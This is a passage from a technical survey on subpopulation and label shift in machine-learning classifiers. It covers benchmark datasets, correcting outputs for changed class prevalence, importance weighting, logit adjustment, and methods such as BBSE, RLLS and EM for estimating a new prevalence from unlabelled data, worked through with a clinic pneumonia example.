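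Other papers simplify the groups, which changes the proportions considerably. Sun and colleagues use a single attribute for whether a comment concerns a minority group. By their count, the largest group makes up 55% of the training set and 65% of the test set, so the proportions do shift somewhat. Yang and colleagues use a smaller version of the dataset with 148,304 training comments, in which the largest group makes up only 21%. Two scores "on CivilComments" may therefore refer to different groups and even to different comments. Sun and colleagues warn that their worst-group figures are not comparable with those based on the finer groups.

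### BREEDS: familiar classes, new subclasses

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, tested something harder than a change of proportions. They wanted to know whether a classifier that has learned "dog" from some breeds can recognize other breeds. Their material was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, which they merged into broader ones. In the task called Living17, each of 17 kinds of animal has four subclasses. Two are in the training set and the other two are in the test set, for example:

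| Class | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Bear | sloth bear, American black bear | polar bear, brown bear |
| Ape | gibbon, orangutan | gorilla, chimpanzee |

The class shares are about the same in the training and test sets because every class has the same number of subclasses. But the subclass proportions within each class, p(z|y), change as much as they can. Every test group is missing from training, so the total variation distance is 1 and reweighting can't help. This is not subpopulation shift under the stricter definition of Koh and colleagues. Accuracy depends on whether the features that identify a bloodhound also help with a papillon.

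The networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained were in most cases more than 30% less accurate on new subclasses. Retraining just the final layer on photographs of those subclasses recovered some of the loss, so the earlier layers had learned something useful about them.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the new subclasses were harder to classify or did not obviously belong with the old ones. They showed people two unnamed groups of training images and asked them to assign test images to one or the other. People did nearly as well on the new subclasses as on the old ones, and in Living17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than people on the old subclasses but less accurate on the new ones.

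The broad classes are partly a matter of judgement, however. Santurkar and colleagues started from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", and edited it by hand, but some odd groupings remain. In their Entity30 task, the test images for "fruit" include corn, and "footwear" includes maillots in training and knee pads in the test set, so a classifier that doesn't recognize a knee pad as footwear has arguably not made a mistake.

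### Digits and objects with resampled classes

Existing datasets seldom contain pure label shift, so researchers create it by resampling. They usually resample MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In CIFAR-10, for example, keeping all the cat images and a random tenth of the truck images makes cats ten times as common relative to trucks. The remaining truck images are still a random sample of trucks, so p(x|truck) is unchanged and label shift holds exactly.

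One simple design raises the share of a single class and keeps the others equal. Another draws all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, draw the new shares as follows, where p₀(y) is the original share of class y in the test set:

q(y) ~ Dirichlet(α · p₀(y))

The average share of each class over many draws is still p₀(y). The parameter α controls how far a single draw strays from that average. The standard deviation of a class's share is

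√( p₀(y) · (1 − p₀(y)) / (α + 1) )

so a smaller α means a more severe shift. The table works this out for ten equally common classes and the four values that Garg and colleagues use. The last column gives the chance that two random test images belong to the same class, averaged over draws.

| α | Standard deviation of a class share | Chance of two images sharing a class |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 points | 10% |
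| 10 | 9 points | 18% |
| 3 | 15 points | 33% |
| 1 | 21 points | 55% |
| 0.5 | 24 points | 70% |

At α = 0.5, one or two classes usually make up most of the test set, which is a far larger change than most deployed classifiers will face. Values of α are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same formula. If each of the ten classes gets the parameter α, rather than α times its share, then α = 1 produces the mild shift in the second row.

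Garg and colleagues resample only the test data, reasoning that people who build a classifier can often choose the proportions of their training set but have little control over the data the classifier receives later.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues sorted 12 datasets by the kind of imbalance they contain. They started from the three-factor form of p(y|x) described earlier, which has one factor each for the core features, the attribute and the class prevalence. If several attributes are independent of one another, both overall and within each class, the attribute factor splits into one factor per attribute.

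They assume that the core factor is the same in training and test, which leaves the attribute factor and the prevalence as possible sources of trouble. This gives four basic types:

| Type | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common in one class than overall | The attribute is unrelated to the class |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much more common than another within a class | Both values are equally common |
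| Class imbalance | One class is much more common than another | Both classes are equally common |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute value never occurs | It does occur |

A dataset can have several types at once. Yang and colleagues mark the main image and text datasets like this:

| Dataset | Types | Change from training to test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | Large change in p(z\|y) |
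| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | Small changes in p(y) and p(z\|y) |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | None beyond chance |
| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | Depends on the choice of groups |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | All subclasses replaced |

The first three types assume a balanced test population, but CelebA's test set is not balanced. Only 13% of the people in it are blond, and men make up 7% of the blond people but 44% of the others. Describing CelebA as a case of spurious correlation and class imbalance therefore compares its training set with an ideal balanced population, not with its own test set.

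The measures that Yang and colleagues use have the same feature. For class imbalance, they use the *entropy* of the class shares, H(y) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y), divided by the largest value it could have with that number of classes. The result is 1 if all classes are equally common and approaches 0 as one class takes over. They measure attribute imbalance in the same way. For spurious correlation, they use the *mutual information* I(z; y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning the attribute, and normalize it:

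2 · I(z; y) / (H(z) + H(y))

This is 0 if attribute and class are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Each of these quantities describes a single population, so a dataset can score as badly imbalanced even if its training and test proportions are identical. For attribute generalization, Yang and colleagues check whether the test set has groups missing from training.

For the training counts, the formula gives about 0.67 for Waterbirds but only 0.11 for CelebA, even though around 5% of the smaller class has the unusual attribute in both datasets. In Waterbirds, a bird on a land background is almost always a landbird. In CelebA, most women are not blond, so knowing that someone is a woman leaves a lot of uncertainty about hair colour.

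The classification differs most from earlier descriptions for MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it as an example of spurious correlation, and Yang and colleagues also describe negation as highly correlated with contradiction, yet they mark the dataset only for attribute imbalance. This is probably because mutual information is an average over all examples. Suppose the three classes are equally common and a negation word occurs in 15% of contradictions and 2.5% of the other pairs. Then 75% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and a model could easily learn to rely on such words. But only one pair in fifteen contains one, so the normalized mutual information is just 0.04. A strong shortcut can therefore have low mutual information if it applies to few examples.

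### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best method often differs from one benchmark to another. In its reanalysis of Yang and colleagues' published scores, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

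They argue that mutual information is a poor guide to these differences because it leaves out how easily a model can learn the attribute and the class. A strong correlation between the two does no harm if the model can't detect the attribute. Their alternative, K, compares two copies of the same model, one trained normally and one trained with more weight on small groups. K is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct labels in the worst group are under the second model than under the first. K is higher for CelebA (2.39) than for Waterbirds (1.32), while mutual information is higher for Waterbirds.

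Bell and colleagues then set three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar values of K should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests models on objects with swapped backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI met the first two but failed the third. The MultiNLI result is less certain because its K comes from a language model, while most of the others come from image models. Bell and colleagues say that such values can't be compared. They also stress that MultiNLI was never intended as a test of spurious correlations.

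They object to CelebA for a different reason. They think nobody should use it as a benchmark, because its task links hair colour to a binary gender label that someone else assigned to the person in the photograph, which reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

CelebA's labels are also unreliable. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) gives examples of inconsistent labels for hats, beards and eyeglasses. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) checked a sample by hand and found that 43.4% of the "bald" labels were wrong, against 0.4% of the "not bald" labels. The unclear definition of "bald" may explain the errors, and "blond" is not much clearer.

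Errors like these matter most in small groups. If 1% of the non-blond men in CelebA's test set were mislabeled "blond", they would make up about 76 of the 180 "blond men". The true number of unpredictable errors must be much lower, because Sagawa and colleagues' best model is right on at least 88% of every group. Still, an error rate too small to notice in the whole dataset could change worst-group accuracy by several points.

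### Pretrained models

Most of these results come from models pretrained on other data before training on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared image models pretrained on the standard ImageNet, on a larger version with about 21,000 classes, and on SWAG, an even larger collection with weaker labels. Worst-group performance improved consistently from each dataset to the next. On the text datasets, the language model BERT was already competitive with the alternatives they tried. All of these models are small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how today's vision-language and language models would perform.

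Pretraining also changes what some of the benchmarks test. The groups in Living17 are new only to a model that has never seen the rest of ImageNet. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) still uses Living17 and Entity30 to test subpopulation shift, but a model pretrained on all of ImageNet has already seen labeled images of both the papillon and the Great Pyrenees. For such a model, the test is closer to remembering the new subclasses than to recognizing them for the first time.

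## Correcting a classifier when the new class prevalence is known

If only class prevalence has changed and the new prevalence is known, a simple calculation converts a classifier's old probabilities into the correct ones. The resampled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet the first condition exactly. In a clinic, that condition must be assumed, and the new prevalence must be estimated, for example from laboratory tests on a sample of patients or from unlabelled X-rays.

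### The formula

Under label shift, Bayes' rule has the same likelihood p(x|y) in both populations. Solving the training version for it gives

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

Substituting this into the deployment version gives

q(y|x) = p(x|y) · q(y) / q(x) = p(y|x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so nobody needs to know it. It is enough to multiply each old posterior by the importance weight of its class and divide by the total:

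q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y) / p(y)] / Σ_c p(c|x) · [q(c) / p(c)]

The Waterbirds calculation was this arithmetic with groups in place of classes.

In the simplified clinic, prevalence rises from 0.1% in August to 5% in January, so the weights are 50 for pneumonia and 0.951 for its absence. The August classifier gives one patient's X-ray a 1% probability of pneumonia. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and 0.99 × 0.951 = 0.941, which add up to 1.441. The corrected probability is 0.5 / 1.441, or about 35%.

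### Log-odds and thresholds

With two classes, the correction is even simpler in terms of odds. The August odds of pneumonia for this patient are 1 to 99, and the correction multiplies them by 50 / 0.951 = 52.6. It multiplies every other patient's odds by the same number. In logarithms, it adds a constant:

log [q(1|x) / q(0|x)] = log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] + log [q(1) / p(1)] − log [q(0) / p(0)]

Here 1 stands for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, and the constant is log 52.6 = 3.96. A neural network usually computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and then applies the *softmax* function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. For any number of classes, adding log q(y) − log p(y) to the logit for each class y before the softmax has the same effect as the formula above. Hong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed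 Visual Recognition*, call this post-compensated softmax.

If the clinic only needs a yes or no, it can change the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. A January probability of 50% corresponds to August odds of 1 to 52.6, so the clinic should flag anyone whose August probability is above 1.9%.

| August probability | January probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 35% |
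| 1.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 98% |

The second row is a useful check because a patient whose X-ray carries no information should have a probability equal to the prevalence in each month.

The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change measures that depend only on order, such as the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The shift doesn't change the AUC either, because the two patients are drawn separately from the ill and the healthy, and only the proportions of these groups have changed. A clinic that monitors only the AUC therefore wouldn't notice that its probabilities had become wrong.

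With three or more classes, correcting for new prevalences can change which patients rank as more likely to have a given disease. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 30%, 70% and 0% for diseases A, B and C, and another has 40%, 0% and 60%. The second is more likely to have A. If C becomes ten times as common relative to the other two, the first patient's probability of A stays at 30%, but the second's falls to about 6%.

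### Why the old probabilities must be calibrated

The correction needs no retraining because the classifier has already learned how strongly each image indicates pneumonia, and that hasn't changed. But the old probabilities have to be right, because the correction can turn small errors in them into large ones. If the correct August probability is 1% and the classifier outputs 0.5% or 2%, hardly anyone would notice the error in August, but the corrected January probability would be 21% or 52% instead of 35%.

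Overconfidence is a more common problem in neural networks. A network might give the same patient log-odds of −12 when the right value is −4.6. Adding 3.96 then raises the probability to only 0.03%, so the correction has almost no practical effect.

The usual remedy is to calibrate the network first, on labelled examples kept out of training. *Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one number, chosen to make the probabilities fit those examples. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that on CIFAR-10 this often left a systematic bias, in which the average probability of a class differed from its actual share. Variants that also add a constant for each class had much less of this bias. Alexandari et al. also recommend using the average calibrated prediction for p(y) in the formula,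 instead of the share of labels, so that any remaining bias partly cancels out.

In tests on digits, small photographs and retinal scans, correcting outputs calibrated this way did better than two methods that retrain the network. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, but the tests don't isolate the correction step because they also involved estimating the new prevalence.

### Retraining with importance weights

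Retraining puts the same weights into the loss. Instead of the ordinary average, the model minimizes

(1/n) · Σ_i [q(y_i) / p(y_i)] · loss(f(x_i), y_i)

where f is the model and n is the number of training examples. In the clinic, each pneumonia case would count 50 times. Under label shift, the expected value of this weighted loss is the model's loss on the deployment population. Lipton and colleagues used this method once they had estimated the weights.

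Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, retraining and output correction lead to the same probabilities. They differ when the model is too simple. A straight line fitted to curved data has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights used in retraining influence where. Output correction can't refit the line, so retraining has an advantage for simple models. But every new prevalence requires another round of training, and very large weights can make training unstable.

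A more serious problem for large networks is that class weights can lose most of their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks each, but such extreme weights should have produced far more disagreement.

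The same thing happened when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

### Why the weights fade

Let m be the *margin* of a training example, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The standard loss, *cross-entropy*, is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

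w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 50 has the same effect as adding log 50, or about 3.9, to the required margin. That is a large change when margins are around 5. But a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, and when margins reach 100, an extra 3.9 makes little difference.

When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear classifier converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving a training example a weight of 50 is the same as including 50 copies of it, and copies don't move this boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory behind this, including for nonlinear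 networks that separate the training data.

How much this matters depends on how long people train. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data, whereas the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to stabilize in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Lipton and colleagues trained for only 10 passes in their earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, and the weights still had an effect at that point.

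Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early period. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it improved on all three distinctions together, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data, and this strength is about √10 times greater for the common digits. Weights even out the learning speeds, but the final state is the same with or without them.

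Stopping training early therefore preserves some of the effect of weighting. So does L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalize large parameters and didn't help. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and that it is unclear how to choose either to get the intended effect. A weight of 50 may no longer produce a 50-fold correction, which is a strong reason to correct calibrated outputs instead.

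Another option is to change the loss. Wang and colleagues use one that falls like 1/m when the margin m is large. Giving a class more weight then makes its margin larger by a constant factor, which still matters when all margins grow. In a model of label shift, they proved that the resulting classifier's error goes to zero with enough data, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe. The best weight in this model is the cube of the class ratio. On real images, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, but discarding surplus examples of the common class also worked well.

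Weights can also keep their effect when the model can't fit the training data perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies such a case, in which only the last layer of a network is retrained, on data that this layer can't separate.

### Class imbalance and logit adjustment

Researchers studying class imbalance usually start with skewed training data and aim for equal performance on every class. The standard measure is *balanced error*, the average of the per-class error rates. Under label shift, this equals the ordinary error rate in a population where all classes are equally common, so class imbalance is the special case of label shift in which q(y) is uniform.

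The correction then subtracts log p(y) from each logit, up to a constant. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, predict the class with the largest value of

f_y(x) − τ · log p(y)

where f_y(x) is the logit of class y. Setting τ = 1 gives the exact correction, which, as they note, was already standard for artificially balanced samples. Choosing another τ is equivalent to dividing all logits by τ first, as in temperature scaling, so a value above 1 suits an overconfident network.

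The adjustment can also go into the training loss:

loss = −log [ e^(f_y(x) + τ · log p(y)) / Σ_c e^(f_c(x) + τ · log p(c)) ]

With τ = 1, training fits the sum f_c(x) + log p(c) to the skewed data. The offset log p(c) accounts for prevalence, so the network's score f_c(x) doesn't have to. Dropping the offset at deployment leaves scores that suit a balanced population. Adjusting these scores for the same shift would correct for prevalence twice.

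Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived the same loss from label shift and called it balanced softmax. They multiply each e^(f_c(x)) by the number of training examples in class c. Each count is p(c) times the size of the training set, and that size cancels out of the fraction, so the result is the logit-adjusted loss with τ = 1. They also derived a version that uses the fourth root of the class sizes, from a bound on the error. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, accuracy was 77.4% with the ordinary softmax, 78.4% with the fourth root and 83.1% with the full class sizes.

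If one class is 100 times as common as the other, a weight outside the logarithm can multiply the gradient from a misclassified rare example by 100. With an offset inside the logarithm, the loss for that example is log(1 + 100 · e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and its slope is never steeper than 1. On a similarly skewed CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues measured 45.3% accuracy with the ordinary loss, 42.3% with class weights and 50.3% with balanced softmax. For large margins, though, the offset loss is close to 100 · e^(−m), as it would be with a weight of 100. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the offset, like a weight, loses its effect without regularization or early stopping.

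Menon and colleagues report these balanced errors on four *long-tailed* datasets, in which a few classes have most of the examples:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Adjusted outputs, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Adjusted outputs, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

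Most of the gain comes from adjusting the outputs, which takes almost no computation. The figures for the best τ slightly overstate performance, since the best value isn't known in advance.

The adjustment removes a bias against rare classes but adds no information about what they look like. Hong and colleagues corrected a network trained on the long-tailed ImageNet and raised its accuracy from 14% to 34% on classes with fewer than 20 training images, while its accuracy on classes with more than 100 fell from 68% to 64%. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) relates the remaining difficulty to the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed, because a handful of training images may represent a class so poorly that its test images look quite different.

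Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) divides by the average probability that the trained model gives each class rather than by the class's share of the training data, because the two can differ. Applied to six existing methods on each dataset, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist.

Combining corrections can overshoot. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), logit adjustment alone gave 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, drawing training examples equally from all classes gave 45.8%, and using both gave 45.0%. The combination improved accuracy on rare classes but greatly reduced it on common ones. Ren and colleagues saw a similar loss on CIFAR-100 but a gain on CIFAR-10.

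### When a uniform target is the wrong one

Long-tailed benchmarks nearly always have balanced test sets, but deployment populations are seldom balanced. Hong and colleagues trained on ImageNet classes with a 256:1 imbalance and varied the class proportions in the test set. In the table, "same" means the classes common in training were also common in the test set, and "reversed" means those classes were rare in the test set.

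| Accuracy | 50:1, same | 5:1, same | Uniform | 5:1, reversed | 50:1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 66.3% | 57.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 27.9% |
| Balanced softmax | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.1% | 46.5% | 39.7% |
| Softmax corrected to the actual test shares | 66.6% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 49.3% | 49.0% |

Balancing lowered the score by almost four points when the test data was skewed much like the training data, and it made no difference at about 5:1. Correcting to the actual class shares was best in every column, but it requires knowing those shares.

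Balancing distorts probabilities even more. If the August clinic corrected its classifier to a uniform target, the patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia would be given a 91% chance. The average prediction across all patients would be about 19%, although only 0.1% are ill. The balanced classifier would flag everyone with a shadow and classify 98.0% of patients correctly, while a classifier that flagged no one would classify 99.9% correctly.

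A clinic that never flags anyone is useless, but it is better to handle the costs of errors separately from the correction for prevalence. If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag anyone whose correct probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. Even in August, patients with a shadow have a 4% probability, so the clinic should flag them. Minimizing balanced error also sets a cost ratio, but prevalence determines that ratio. In August, a missed case counts as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

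Balanced training data can still be useful. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers from each class if the future prevalence is unknown, so that no class is short of examples. The classifier's outputs then need correcting from the 50% prevalence in training to the prevalence in the clinic, which changes the patient's 91% back to 1% in August and 35% in January.

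## Estimating the new class prevalence from unlabelled data

Counting the old classifier's predictions on the new inputs can give the wrong estimate of the new prevalence. In the simplified clinic, the classifier flags 5.9% of January's patients, but only 5% have pneumonia. Averaging the classifier's outdated probabilities is much worse, giving an estimate of 0.25%. Confusion-matrix methods correct the counts, and maximum-likelihood methods correct the probabilities.

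### Correcting the counts

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate). This month it flags 34% of all patients. If π is the prevalence, then

0.34 = 0.9 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π)

and so π = (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3. The prevalence is 30%, four points below the share of patients flagged.

This estimate assumes that the old error rates still hold. Under label shift they do, because the X-rays within each group, ill and healthy, look the same as before. If the disease also starts to look different, the rates change and the estimate is wrong.

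Lipton and colleagues extended the calculation to any number of classes and called it *Black Box Shift Estimation* (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Let ŷ be the predicted class and w(y) = q(y) / p(y) the importance weight of class y. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) · w(y)

There is one equation for each predicted class and one unknown weight for each true class. Written with matrices, the system is μ = C · w. Here μ lists the shares of the predicted classes in deployment, and C is the confusion matrix, with each entry a share of all training examples. The solution is w = C⁻¹ · μ. The procedure has four steps:

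1. Split the labelled data in half and train the classifier on one half.
2. Measure C on the other half, since the classifier would make too few errors on examples it was trained on.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled inputs and record μ.
4. Solve for the weights, replace any negative ones with zero, and multiply each by p(y) to get the new prevalence.

If half of the training patients were ill, the equations for the example are 0.45 · w(ill) + 0.05 · w(healthy) = 0.34 and 0.05 · w(ill) + 0.45 · w(healthy) = 0.66. The weights are 0.6 and 1.4, which again gives a prevalence of 30%. Negative weights can arise by chance when a class is rare. If the classifier flagged only 8% of patients, which is below its false-positive rate of 10%, the formula would give a prevalence of −2.5%.

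The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but C must be invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. With more classes, no column of C can be a weighted sum of the others. A classifier that can't tell bacterial from viral pneumonia has proportional columns for the two, so the method can estimate their combined prevalence but not the prevalence of each. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes.

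A rare class can cause the same problem. In the August clinic, patients with a shadow have a 4% chance of pneumonia, so a classifier that always picks the more probable class would flag nobody, and C would not be invertible. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions fixes this, a variant that Lipton and colleagues call BBSE-soft. In August, the average predicted probability of pneumonia is 3.08% among ill patients and 0.097% among healthy ones. In January, the average over all patients is 0.246%. The estimated January prevalence is therefore (0.246 − 0.097) / (3.08 − 0.097), or 5%, which is correct even though the classifier's predicted probabilities are out of date.

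### How accurate the estimate is

The estimate has two sources of random error: the labelled data used to measure C and the unlabelled data used to measure μ. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples and k classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ_min²) · ( ‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m )

where ŵ is the estimate and σ_min is the smallest *singular value* of C. This number is the smallest factor by which C can scale the length of a vector, so it measures how faintly a change in prevalence can show up in the predictions. In the balanced example, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 30% changes the weights by −0.4 and +0.4, but it changes the predicted shares by only −0.16 and +0.16. The factor is 0.4, and here that is σ_min. Solving for the weights reverses the shrinkage and magnifies any noise in the predicted shares by the same factor.

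With 1,000 unlabelled patients and exactly known error rates, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the standard error would be 7.9 points, and the clinic would need about 18 times as many patients for the same precision. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ_min, which can be computed from labelled training data alone. But if a class is rare in training, no classifier has a large σ_min, because even a perfect classifier's σ_min is only the share of the rarest class.

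Errors in the measured rates matter most when the disease is rare. If the August clinic believed its false-positive rate was 2% when it was really 2.5%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.74% instead of the true 0.1%. In January, the same mistake would give 5.6% instead of 5%.

Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, an older method that looks for weights that make the training inputs resemble the new inputs. On MNIST, kernel mean matching's error fell more slowly than BBSE's as the data grew. It also became too computationally demanding beyond about 8,000 examples, because it inverts a matrix with a row for every example, whereas BBSE's matrix has a row for every class. BBSE did worse than the baseline on very small datasets because it trains its classifier on only half of the labelled data.

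### Correcting only as far as the data allow

A noisy estimate can be worse than none. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore proposed a variant, RLLS, that pulls the weights towards 1, their value when nothing has changed. It estimates the difference θ = w − 1 by minimizing

‖C · θ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖

where b is the change in the predicted shares between training and deployment. The first term asks for a shift that explains this change, and the second penalizes large shifts. The penalty Δ is meant to reflect the uncertainty in C. In experiments, one hundredth of the theoretical value worked better, so in practice it is a setting to tune.

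The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the paper's rule is to apply the full correction if

m ≥ 1 / [ θ_max² · (σ_min − 1/√n)² ]

and none otherwise, where θ_max is the length of the largest shift the user wants to guard against. For the shift from 50% to 30%, θ has length 0.57. With 1,000 labelled examples, the rule asks for about 23 unlabelled examples if σ_min is 0.4, but for about 9,300 if it is 0.05.

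Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 1,000 labelled images. Five of the digits each made up 1% of the training set, and all ten were equally common in deployment. The uncorrected classifier was best with very few unlabelled images, a partial correction was best with between 10 and 500, and the full correction was best above 1,000. RLLS beat BBSE in all their settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the uncorrected classifier sometimes beat both. Those comparisons also involve retraining with the estimated weights, which has its own problems in large networks, so they don't measure the quality of the estimates alone.

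### Detecting a shift

Testing whether prevalence has changed doesn't require solving for the weights. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, q(y) = p(y) if and only if the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both populations. A standard two-sample test can therefore compare the classifier's outputs on held-out training data with its outputs on new data. This is much easier than comparing the inputs directly when they are images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

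Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 20,000 images in each sample, after removing some of the fives from the training data. When there was no shift, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When half of the fives were missing, it detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test on the images and almost as reliably as an ideal test that used the true labels. The test detected smaller shifts when the classifier was trained for five passes through the data instead of one.

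A change in the predictions shows that the inputs have changed, whether or not the label shift assumption holds, but it doesn't show that prevalence is the cause. Without the assumption, the inputs can also change without affecting the predicted shares.

If shifts are sporadic, Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting the classifier only after a test has found a shift. But a clinic that tests every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift. Sequential tests limit the total chance of a false alarm no matter how often the clinic tests, but they require stronger evidence each time.

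### Correcting the probabilities

The method of Saerens and colleagues from 2002 starts with the old probabilities and improves them in rounds. It is an example of *expectation maximization* (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the labels are missing. The first guess for the new prevalence is the training prevalence, and two steps then alternate:

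1. Correct every patient's probabilities as if the current guess were the true prevalence.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients, and use the result as the next guess.

The first step is the formula for a known prevalence from the previous section. Suppose half of the training patients were ill and the classifier gives five new patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The first average is 0.54. The odds of illness are therefore multiplied by 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17 in the next round, which raises every probability a little:

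| Guess used for the correction | Corrected probabilities | Next guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900, 0.800, 0.100, 0.200, 0.700 | 0.540 |
| 0.540 | 0.914, 0.824, 0.115, 0.227, 0.733 | 0.563 |
| 0.563 | 0.920, 0.837, 0.125, 0.243, 0.750 | 0.575 |
| … | … | … |
| 0.59 | 0.929, 0.853, 0.139, 0.266, 0.772 | 0.59 |

The rounds end when the average equals the guess used to compute it, which happens at about 0.59. A single round isn't enough, because each average is biased towards the guess used to compute it. In the January clinic, the guess goes from 0.1% to 0.25%, then to 0.58%, 1.2%, 2.2% and 3.2%, and eventually settles at 5%.

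EM often gets stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, but that can't happen here. Each round increases the likelihood of the new inputs, whose logarithm is

Σ_k log ( Σ_y [ p(y|x_k) / p(y) ] · q(y) ) + constant

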